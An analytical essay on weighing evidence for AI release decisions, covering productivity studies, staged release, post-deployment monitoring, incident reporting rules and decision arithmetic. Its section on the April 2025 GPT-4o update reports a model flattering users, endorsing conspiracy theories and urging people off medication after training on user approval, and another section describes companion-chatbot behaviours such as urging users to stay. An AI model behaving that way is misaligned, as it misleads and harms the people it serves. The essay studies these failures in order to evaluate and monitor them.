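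The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. The clinics also already had regular audits and peer review, so their patients may have been getting better care than they would elsewhere. A newer model might give better advice, but that would help little if clinicians kept ignoring good advice.

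### More code, little more software

Software is useful for studying these steps because developers leave records at each stage of production. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

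Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases is a little unfair. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is still far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. Someone has to review the code, combine it with other work and decide that it is ready. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before, X, with human effort, H. Their estimate of how poorly one substitutes for the other (an elasticity of 0.25) gives, if we assume equal weights for simplicity,

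Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Y equals 1 when X and H are both 1. Tripling X while H stays the same raises Y by only 24%, and no increase in X alone could raise it by more than 26%. A better coding score would then add almost nothing until people or other tools could do the later work faster.

New software may go unused. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also had no data on software that companies write for internal use, where many of the gains could be.

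*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests (proposed changes that have passed review) within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, compared with 21.2 before, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise came from company-wide changes. The main estimate for the effect of AI itself is a factor of 1.46, but the researchers are cautious about its exact size because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

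The developers don't seem to have met the target by padding their numbers. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. He et al. treat this as evidence against gaming, but say their checks don't show how useful the added code was.

Colleagues had more work to review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review covered 84% by the end, up from about 19%. The company's monthly bill for one of its AI tools also rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human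 reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code people wrote. An employer can at least weigh the reviewer's lost time against the author's gain, but a volunteer who reviews changes from strangers loses that time without sharing in the gain.

### What users' choices reveal

Many people would say such studies are unnecessary because users can judge for themselves. Someone who pays for a product every month presumably finds it worth more than the price, and knows more about their own work than a researcher does. This is often right, and we rarely ask for more evidence of benefit for ordinary consumer products.

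Users can misjudge how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but there is no obvious reason why people should have become better at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

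Becker's organisation, METR, began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers. METR (2026) reports that developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), while new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers the data unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed the developers and tasks that AI helps most, so its estimates of the time saved are likely too low.

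The refusals are evidence too. A developer who turns down $50 an hour rather than work without AI gives up money, so the choice deserves more weight than a survey answer. But the reasons for refusing are hard to determine. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, so some developers might have declined the lower rate anyway. Others may have cared more about comfort than speed. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Less tiring work benefits the developer, but an employer or a customer can't infer from it whether the software is better.

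People may also do more work without doing more of what matters. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much the value of their work had increased were only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour that would have taken days, but that the project hardly needed. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence, since nobody had to pay and employers receive much of the value. METR also examined the seven people with the most extreme claims. It could see public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

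Usage is an even worse guide to benefit when users didn't choose the product. In the company that He and colleagues studied, heavy use partly reflected an instruction from management. Other products benefit their users but harm other people. A charity would pay for the AI that raised more money than professional canvassers, but if donors then gave less to other charities, total giving might not rise. Usage is most convincing as evidence of benefit when people choose the product freely, see the results soon and bear any harms themselves.

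### Benefits that take time, and the cost of waiting

A better argument for releasing first is that some benefits don't appear until people have used a system for a while. In He and colleagues' data, developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, 1.51 times their old rate after three months, and 1.99 times after nine. A two-week trial before release might have measured the first 12% and missed the rest. The later growth is less certain, because productive developers may use AI more. Two stricter statistical methods also gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, and the 18% was not statistically significant. Still, people plausibly need months to learn a new tool. Criminals can learn with practice too, which is a reason to expect a short test to understate misuse as well.

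Withholding a useful system can also harm people. Michigan Public reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until an AI tool prompted her to check his heart. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent the child home. One case doesn't show how often the tool helps, but if the clinic had waited for proof, that child might have gone untreated.

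Bilal Mateen, who co-authored the trial, says that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Enrolling that many at the Kenyan clinics' rate would take more than three years. If the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, about 350 people in the comparison group would suffer failures that it could have prevented. If it causes one extra failure per 1,000, about 70 people in the AI group would suffer failures because of it. The clinics would also have better models well before the trial ended.

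The tool cost four cents per patient, and the trial found no sign that it was unsafe, although it was too small to rule out rare harms. A clinic could reasonably adopt it on the evidence of better treatment plans alone. Acting on such incomplete evidence would be harder to defend for a system that might contribute to a catastrophe, because a mistaken release could do far more harm.

How much people lose from a delay depends on what they can use in the meantime. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, programmers could still use Opus 4.8, so they lost only the difference between the two. Marginal risk also depends on what else is available, and a developer should assess benefit and risk in the same way. If rivals' models already do the same things, a release adds little harm but also little benefit. A company that counts all the good its model does, but only the harm that no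 other model could do, is using two different baselines.

### One ability on both sides

A model that finds unknown software flaws can help the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Which side gains more depends on who gets access first and how quickly each can act. Let f be the number of days defenders need to find a flaw with the model, r the days they need to repair it and get the repair installed, a the days attackers need to build a working attack, and h the defenders' head start. The flaw is then open to attack for

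f + r − h − a days,

or not at all if the result is negative.

Suppose f is 5, r is 30 and a is 10. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have 25 days to use the flaw. If defenders get it 30 days early, as a restricted release might allow, attackers have none. But a hospital with old machines and few technicians might need 200 days to install the repair, which would leave it exposed for 165 days even with the head start. Attackers may also need less time once the repair is public, because they can study it to find the flaw.

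A better model doesn't necessarily improve the balance. Suppose it cuts f from 5 days to 1 and a from 10 days to 2. Without a head start, the exposure rises from 25 days to 29, because attackers save 8 days while defenders save only 4, and the repair takes as long as before. Demirer and colleagues found the same bottleneck in ordinary programming. Finding flaws faster helps defenders much less if they can't also write, check and install repairs faster.

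The choice of early users is just as important. A large software company can repair a flaw for all its customers, so giving it early access may protect people who have never heard of the model. A small hospital can't do that, but it may need the most help with its own network. Early access gives defenders a head start only until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere.

### How companies treat benefit

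Frontier developers' safety frameworks are mainly about harm. Neither of the two reports behind an OpenAI release decision is about benefit, and the company did not quantify how much it expected Astra to help defenders. Anthropic advises counting refusals of harmless requests, which detects one way a model can fail its users but does not measure what they gain when it answers.

A company's safety rules can reasonably concentrate on the victims of a cyberattack rather than on customers, because customers can judge a product and stop paying for it, whereas the victims never agreed to the risk. This reasoning is weaker once the company knows that a model is dangerous. The benefit is then its reason for accepting the remaining risk, and the people who bear that risk can fairly ask for evidence of that benefit.

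*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, assesses accuracy, safety and usefulness separately. An answer can be accurate and safe but useless because the patient can't understand it or act on it. The paper treats benchmarks as a necessary start that can't validate real-world performance. It cites a review of more than 760 evaluation papers that found too much attention to accuracy and too little to safety and practical value.

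Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues find usefulness the hardest of the three to assess. They consider a person's true benefit nearly impossible to measure fully, so they assess prerequisites instead, such as whether an answer is complete, understandable and practical. But an expert can rate an answer as understandable without watching a patient try to use it. They therefore also recommend usability tests and clinical pilots before a broad release, and hope that monitoring will eventually include health outcomes.

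A developer could not run trials for every use of a general-purpose model, but it could test the few benefits it cites as reasons for release. For Astra, OpenAI could report how many flaws defenders repaired with the model's help, how many they would have repaired without it, and how many were still open when attackers found them.

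## What evidence from use can add

OpenAI can't know how many flaws defenders will repair with Astra's help until defenders have worked with it for a while. Before release, a developer also has to make assumptions about what people will ask the system to do, how often they will try to misuse it and what will happen when they act on its answers. The developer can observe these things only after release, through post-deployment monitoring, which collects evidence on use, incidents and harm. This evidence comes from real users with their own tools and instructions, so the developer no longer has to infer their behaviour from a test. However, people are exposed to the system's risks before the developer can measure them in this way.

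### Who holds the evidence

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes three sources of evidence, which different organisations usually hold. One of those organisations is the model host, the company whose servers run the model. The host need not be the company that trained the model.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can show | What it misses |
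|---|---|---|---|
| How organisations build the model into products, and how much they use it | The model host | How heavily an industry depends on one model, and the number of uses needed to calculate a rate | What happened in any one conversation |
| What happens within an application, such as requests, answers, tool use and complaints | The company that runs the application | What people really use the system for, and where it fails them | What users did next, and the effects on anyone else |
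| Incidents and wider effects | Victims, hospitals, police, news organisations, statistical agencies | Actual harm | Harm that nobody notices or reports, and often whether AI had any part in it |

Suppose a security company builds M into a network scanner, runs it on a cloud provider's servers, and sells it to a hospital. One night, the computer that stores the hospital's X-rays crashes during a scan. The cloud provider knows how many requests M handled that night, the security company has a log of M's commands, and the hospital knows that its doctors had no X-rays for six hours. Until somebody combines these records, nobody can tell whether M caused the crash, let alone how often it causes crashes. Stein and colleagues want governments to arrange this, because companies have little incentive to share what they know and outside researchers can't make them.

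Sometimes one company holds most of the records. For example, OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and runs the application. When Duolingo, a language-learning company, built a product on GPT-4, the data passed through both companies. But users and application developers often expect the company hosting a model not to look at their data. Stein and colleagues suggest analysing anonymised conversations or asking users to donate theirs. Donated conversations probably contain very little misuse, since few people who misuse a model would volunteer theirs.

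*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows why the developer's own data may not be enough. Speech recognition systems make more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with other speakers. A developer can measure this error rate, but if a court uses the system to write transcripts, only the court can find out whether the mistakes enter the official record and affect judgments. Neither the developer nor any single court would see whether such mistakes, across many courts and years, widen existing inequalities.

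Even complete records do not settle every dispute. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that the scores predicted reoffending equally accurately for both groups. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, so more data would not have resolved their disagreement. The paper adds that the correct answers needed to judge a deployed system may arrive late or never. A clinic may learn only weeks later that an AI tool's diagnosis was wrong, and it may learn nothing about a patient who goes elsewhere.

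### From a count of incidents to a rate of harm

Suppose M's developer receives 40 reports in a year that a hospital computer failed within a day of an M scan. That number means little until we know how many scans hospitals ran. If they ran 200,000, a reported failure followed one scan in 5,000.

The developer also needs a comparison, because hospital computers fail anyway. If 15 failures followed every 100,000 scans with the old software, we would expect 30 after 200,000 scans. M's 40 recorded failures are then 10 more than expected, or one extra per 20,000 scans, and chance alone would produce 40 or more about one year in 20. The comparison is fair only if hospitals record failures in the same way for both products. If the old software logged every failure automatically, but staff report only one in four of the failures that follow an M scan, the true number for M is 160 and the excess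 is 130.

Even a large excess doesn't prove that M caused the failures, since hospitals with old and unreliable machines may have been the most eager to buy it. The developer could check whether M had sent a command to each machine just before it failed, or compare the same hospitals before and after they adopted M. (All these figures are invented.)

Drug regulators have long dealt with the same problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, through which US health agencies collect reports of illness after vaccination. Officials look for an illness that appears more often than its normal rate, as myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, did after COVID-19 vaccination. Such an excess leads them to investigate further, but doesn't yet establish that the vaccine causes the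 illness. According to Stein and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration also connects the effects of drugs across the population with individual doctors' observations, and can then require a new warning or take a drug off the market.

AI developers have a harder task in some ways. A vaccination happens on a known date, and health services know roughly how many people have had one. People may use a chatbot every day for dozens of purposes, so almost anything that happens to them happens shortly after they used it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. A misfortune that happens to one person in 10,000 in an average week would happen to 50,000 of those users that week even if ChatGPT had no effect.

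Public incident databases can't supply the missing denominator. Dai and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD mainly collect news events involving any AI system. One entry reports that New Orleans police used banned facial-recognition software. The entry is about police conduct and doesn't show how often the software makes mistakes. More entries might mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become more interested in it.

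### What a staged release can catch

In a staged release, the developer gives a system to a few users, looks for problems, and then expands access. How much this can reveal depends on how common the harm is and how many people report it. A harm with rate p has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of occurring at least once in n independent conversations. If people report only a fraction r of cases, replacing p with rp gives the chance of at least one report. The table covers a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, when people report one case in ten. The last column assumes that the developer's staff need three similar reports to notice a pattern.

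| Conversations | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least three reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 10% | 0.02% |
| 1 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 63% | 8% |
| 10 million | 100 | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

A trial of 10,000 conversations will probably contain no case of the harm, so finding none tells the developer very little. A million conversations will almost certainly contain several cases, but there is a 37% chance that nobody reports any of them. For a 95% chance of receiving at least three reports, the developer needs about 6.3 million conversations, by which time the harm will have occurred about 63 times.

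Stages also need to last long enough for reports to arrive. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, users take a week to report it, and the service handles a million conversations a day, about 70 more cases will occur between the first case that a user reports and the arrival of that report. A developer that expands access every three days would be acting on reports from two stages earlier.

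Early users may also not include the people the harm affects. Suppose the harm occurs only in conversations with people in a mental health crisis, which make up 1% of the total, and in one in 1,000 of those. The overall rate is again one in 100,000. If the developer first releases the system to staff at security companies, who use it for work, it may see no cases however long it waits.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues mention silent shadow trials as another form of controlled deployment for medical systems. The system works on real cases, but nobody acts on its answers. Such a trial can reveal mistakes without exposing patients to them, though it can't show how doctors would respond to the advice.

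Some harms develop too slowly to appear during a release stage of any practical length. If users take six months to become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, a two-week trial won't include any cases. Other harms fall on people who don't use the system. Someone who loses money to a scam usually doesn't know which model wrote the messages, and the scammer won't tell the developer.

Staged release is least useful when a harm is both severe and irreversible. It limits how many cases occur before the developer reacts, which helps considerably if each case is a misleading answer about a tax form. But if the first case could kill thousands of people, the developer can't responsibly wait for it to confirm the risk. The developer has to rely on evidence from before the release, or on early signs such as failed attempts.

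A staged release also depends on the developer being able to stop it. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from everyone because it ran the model on servers it controlled, but no company can recall weights that people have downloaded. The developer may not be able to monitor how people use those weights either. Stein and colleagues note that when people run open-weight models on rented cloud servers, a host still receives usage data. When people use their own hardware, the data are scattered among many small users and very difficult to collect on a large scale. A developer that offers the model through a monitored service before publishing the weights would know more about ordinary use, but nothing about what people will do once they can remove the refusal training.

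### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Staged release works only if the developer measures the right thing. OpenAI learned this when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version became sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This fault was common, unlike the rare harm in the table, yet OpenAI still released the update after tests and a trial with users.

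OpenAI's automated tests of the model, including tests of its behaviour, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked the new version.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model and judge how it behaves, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The numbers were favourable but a few testers were uneasy, and OpenAI released the update because users had liked it.

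The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had partly trained the model to do well on the measure the test used. One change in the update was a new training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI counted the same ratings in the A/B test. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the model deserved that approval. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the fault. In a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

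OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Complaints soon spread on social media. Dai and colleagues report that users described answers that encouraged them to stop taking medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

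OpenAI then promised several changes to its release process:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and faults of personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and improve both its automated tests and its A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.
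- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to act on testers' impressions is probably the most important, because it covers faults that nobody has thought to measure. It is also the hardest to keep, because testers must often feel that a new model is slightly off, and usually the measurements are right and the release goes well. OpenAI doesn't say how strong or widely shared an impression must be to outweigh a favourable A/B test.

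Evidence from use revealed the fault within days and allowed OpenAI to correct it, but it didn't establish how much harm the update had caused. Neither of the company's accounts includes an estimate of how many people stopped taking medication or made a rash decision because of it. Some users had deliberately coaxed the model into alarming answers to show what it would do. Although their posts were good evidence that the model could give such answers, they didn't reliably indicate how often it gave them to people who needed sound advice.

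### Detecting risk in conversations

A developer could look for such faults in its own records without waiting for complaints. But psychological harm is hard to find in a transcript because it may build up over months and depends on the person. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft propose looking for risky behaviour by the model instead. They chose eight behaviours that might contribute to harm. In four, the model claims to be conscious, to have emotions, to have a body, or to have lived a human life. In the other four, it encourages the user to stay for its sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to always agree with the user, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

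Their best detector uses a classifier that needs little compute to pick out suspicious answers, then a language model to check only those. On answers that a person had already labelled, 86% of the detector's flags were correct on average, and it found 76% of the cases. When the researchers checked flagged answers from people whose chats showed signs of delusion, about 97% of the flags were correct. For conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, the estimate was 76%, from only 100 checked flags. They could not estimate how many cases the detector missed in these collections, so its flag rates don't show how common the behaviours are.

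The two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of 10,066 answers sampled from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. This figure is puzzling because an answer counts only if both stages flag it, so the detector should flag no more answers than the language model alone, apart from random variation. Yet Akpinar and colleagues report that the language model alone flagged only 0.4%.

In 705 conversations from the delusion study, once the model had shown one of the flagged behaviours, it was roughly four to seven times as likely as usual to show it again in its next answer. A monitor that looks at whole conversations can therefore distinguish a single odd remark from a persistent pattern. But it measures only the model's behaviour, not the effect on the user. Akpinar and colleagues warn against treating a flag as evidence that anyone was harmed, or using it to judge a particular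 user.

Researchers would have to study people as well as transcripts to find out whether the behaviours cause harm. Comparing users who receive many flagged answers with those who receive few would not be enough, because lonely people may seek out a chatbot that says it misses them and might have become more isolated anyway. A better study would randomly give some users a version that avoids these behaviours and assess everyone's wellbeing some months later. If the groups didn't differ, a falling flag rate would not be evidence that users had become safer.

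The detector also finds only the eight behaviours its designers chose. These include an explicit promise of unconditional agreement, but not the everyday flattery that was GPT-4o's main fault, so the detector might have missed much of the problem in April 2025.

### Collecting users' reports

People affected by an AI system may notice faults that no one has thought to look for, so Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting". Anyone who thinks a particular system has harmed them, or nearly harmed them, can submit a report. An administrator combines the reports over time and acts when they form a pattern. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a government agency. For example, a clinician who sees an AI tool make one mistake about a medicine when writing up an appointment would probably just correct it. A hospital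 group that collects reports from its staff might discover that the tool often makes mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule.

Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. People often report faults on social media instead. This worked for GPT-4o because the fault affected nearly everyone and produced funny or shocking screenshots. Reports of wrong advice to people with an uncommon illness would be much less likely to spread online. A formal scheme could also accept reports from people who don't use the system, such as users' relatives or loan applicants whom a bank has turned down, which would partly overcome one of the limits of staged release.

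Reports still can't show how common a problem is. In a separate study of Reddit posts about ChatGPT, Dai and colleagues found that posts describing its use for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone watching the posts could have noticed the increase almost as it happened. But without data on all use, they could not tell how many people used ChatGPT this way or whether GPT-4o had caused the increase.

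Developers can estimate how many cases go unreported by asking a random sample of users. Suppose that a service with 10 million users receives 200 reports of a certain harm. The developer surveys 20,000 users chosen at random and finds four who experienced it. That suggests about 2,000 cases in total, of which people reported one in ten. With only four cases in the survey, however, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 500 to 5,000. The share that people report can also change quickly. If a newspaper covers the problem and users become twice as likely to report it, the number of reports will double even though the harm is no more common than before. (These numbers are invented.)

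Companies can also search all their users' conversations. Anthropic's Clio system groups chats by subject and has Claude label the groups, which can reveal uses that nobody expected. Clio shows what people do with the model, whereas a reporting scheme collects the problems they found with it. Companies still need reports, because a user who follows bad advice and falls ill the next day may never mention it to the chatbot. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints alone are unlikely to be enough in medicine either, and recommend that developers and health organisations also actively look for problems.

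### Rules and methods for monitoring

Organisations that want to monitor an AI system have few established methods to follow. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, describe the problems for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is a part. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. From these they derived six kinds of monitoring:

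- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether the service stays available and consistent;
- human factors, such as whether people can understand the system and its output;
- security against attacks and misuse;
- compliance with laws and policies;
- large-scale impacts on people.

The people Rao and colleagues consulted agreed that monitoring is necessary, but proven methods and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and on monitoring incidents. It is still undecided who should do the monitoring and how often. Rao and colleagues cover measurements of an AI system and whatever it directly interacts with, but not adoption across industries or wider economic trends. An organisation could therefore monitor everything within their scope and still not know, for instance, that half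 the hospitals in a country depended on one model.

The EU has gone further and written monitoring into its code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The part on the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits companies that sign it to gather information about a model's abilities, tendencies and effects for as long as it is on the market. They use this to check whether the risk is still acceptable and whether their report to the EU's AI Office needs updating. The code lists possible methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws and searches of public forums, but lets companies choose among them.

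It is more specific about outside researchers. Unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already passed assessment, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on Sol. These provisions let outside researchers keep testing a model's abilities after release, when elicitation methods may have improved.

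The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. These deadlines start from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
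| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has to report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model contributed to the harm, even indirectly. It has to describe the harm and the events that led to it, and update the report at least every four weeks. The final version is due within 60 days of resolving the incident and includes an analysis of the cause and any connected patterns found in monitoring, such as near misses. Companies also have to look for incidents in outside sources, including police reports, the press and social media.

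This should produce better evidence than a list of news stories, because each report connects the harm to a particular model and what it did. Stein and colleagues note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective action, which is a reason to investigate causes as well as count incidents. But the deadlines start only when a company knows its model was involved, and it may never find out if the model runs on someone else's servers. Latham & Watkins also notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, so companies have some discretion over what they report.

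Raman and colleagues object that the code concentrates on serious incidents and malfunctions and pays less attention to the combined effect of many biased answers. For example, if the GPT-4o update had led someone to stop taking medication and become seriously ill, a company bound by the code would have had 15 days to report the case after learning of it. If the update had instead made the advice given to hundreds of millions of people slightly worse, the total harm might have been greater, but there might have been no single incident to report.

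## Combining the evidence into a decision

Suppose M's developer has gathered evidence on ability, safeguards, conduct, access, benefit and early use, and its specialists agree there is a 2% chance that M is unsafe. They can still disagree about whether to release it, because they may differ on how much risk is acceptable. One may think a 2% chance of more hospitals losing their patient records is far too high, while another thinks M will protect enough hospitals to justify the risk.

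Even the 2% depends on such a judgement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone must decide how many extra attacks a year would be unacceptable before anyone can estimate the chance that M is unsafe. In the risk-management process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, organisations set their criteria for unacceptable risk at the planning stage, before they identify or analyse risks.

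### Weighing two kinds of error

The developer can make two mistakes. It can release a system that is unsafe, or delay one that was safe enough. Let u be the probability that the system is unsafe, given all the evidence, R the cost of releasing an unsafe system, and W the cost of a needless delay. The expected cost of releasing is u × R and the expected cost of holding back is (1 − u) × W, so the developer should release when

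u × R ≤ (1 − u) × W.

Kaur calls R/W the loss ratio, L. Dividing both sides by (1 − u) × R gives

u/(1 − u) ≤ 1/L.

The left side is the odds that the system is unsafe. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, those odds must be no higher than 1 to 100 (a probability of just under 1%) for release to be justified.

These post-test odds equal the prior odds, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the results, Λ, so the rule becomes Λ ≤ 1/(L × O). With even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100, the results have to be at least 100 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. With the same loss ratio, someone who initially put the chance of an unsafe system at 10% would need them to be only about 11 times as likely. Two people can therefore read the same test report, use the same loss ratio and reasonably reach different decisions.

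If skilled attackers break 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones, as assumed earlier, a failed attack campaign favours safety by 9 to 1. Two independent failures raise the ratio to 81 to 1, which is still too little, and three raise it to 729 to 1, which is enough. If the developer instead used a list of prompts that elicits harmful output from a risky system once in 1,000 trials, and from an acceptable one half as often, it would need about 9,200 clean results to reach 100 to 1.

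The arithmetic is easy once someone has chosen L, but no test can measure L, and the people choosing it may not bear the costs. Say that an unsafe release would cost everyone together $1 billion and a needless delay would cost $10 million, so that L is 100. If the developer would pay only $50 million of the harm, in fines and lost customers, but all of the cost of delay, its own loss ratio is 5. It would then gain by releasing M with a 16% chance of being unsafe, when the full costs call for less than 1%. (These amounts are invented.)

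The rule also treats all unsafe systems as equally harmful, although a system can be slightly or disastrously unsafe. And it allows a large enough gain to outweigh any harm, which some people reject when the victims never agreed to the risk. Those people could still use the rule for ordinary losses and set a separate limit on the chance of a catastrophe.

### Benefit, restricted release and waiting

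A developer usually has more choices than releasing to everyone or to no one. The table gives invented values for M over a year, in millions of dollars, compared with not releasing it. The losses are net of any benefit.

| Option | If M is safe enough | If M is unsafe | Expected value with a 2% chance that M is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | +10 | −1,000 | −10.2 |
| Restricted release | +4 | −50 | +2.9 |
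| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One more attack campaign, then the best option | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | +6.8, before the cost of waiting |

If the only alternative is no release, the developer should release M to everyone once the chance that it is unsafe falls below about 1%. If a restricted release is also possible, the chance has to fall below about 0.6%, because a restricted release provides part of the benefit at much less risk.

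A larger benefit can change the choice without any new evidence about danger. If a general release were worth $30 million instead of $10 million when M is safe, its expected value would be $9.4 million, which would make it better than the restricted release. A developer that makes this argument needs the same quality of evidence for the $30 million as for the 2%.

The last row shows the value of waiting. Suppose the developer commissions one more campaign from the skilled attackers. If they fail, the chance that M is unsafe drops to about 0.2% and a general release becomes the best option. If they succeed, it rises to about 16% and the developer should hold M back. Choosing after seeing the result is worth $6.8 million on average, compared with $2.9 million for the best choice available today. The campaign is therefore worth waiting for if the delay costs less than $3.9 million. A month's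 delay would cost less than $1 million if the benefits arrive evenly over the year.

Evidence is worth waiting for only if some possible result would change the decision. A clean run of 520 prompts, which could take a month, would have a likelihood ratio of 0.77. It would reduce the 2% probability to about 1.5%, and the restricted release would still be the best option.

In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller-scale training to gather more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Stricter security standards also caused significant costs and delays to its research. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. This rule will sometimes interrupt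 harmless work, but OpenAI evidently considers that much less harmful than letting a real breach continue.

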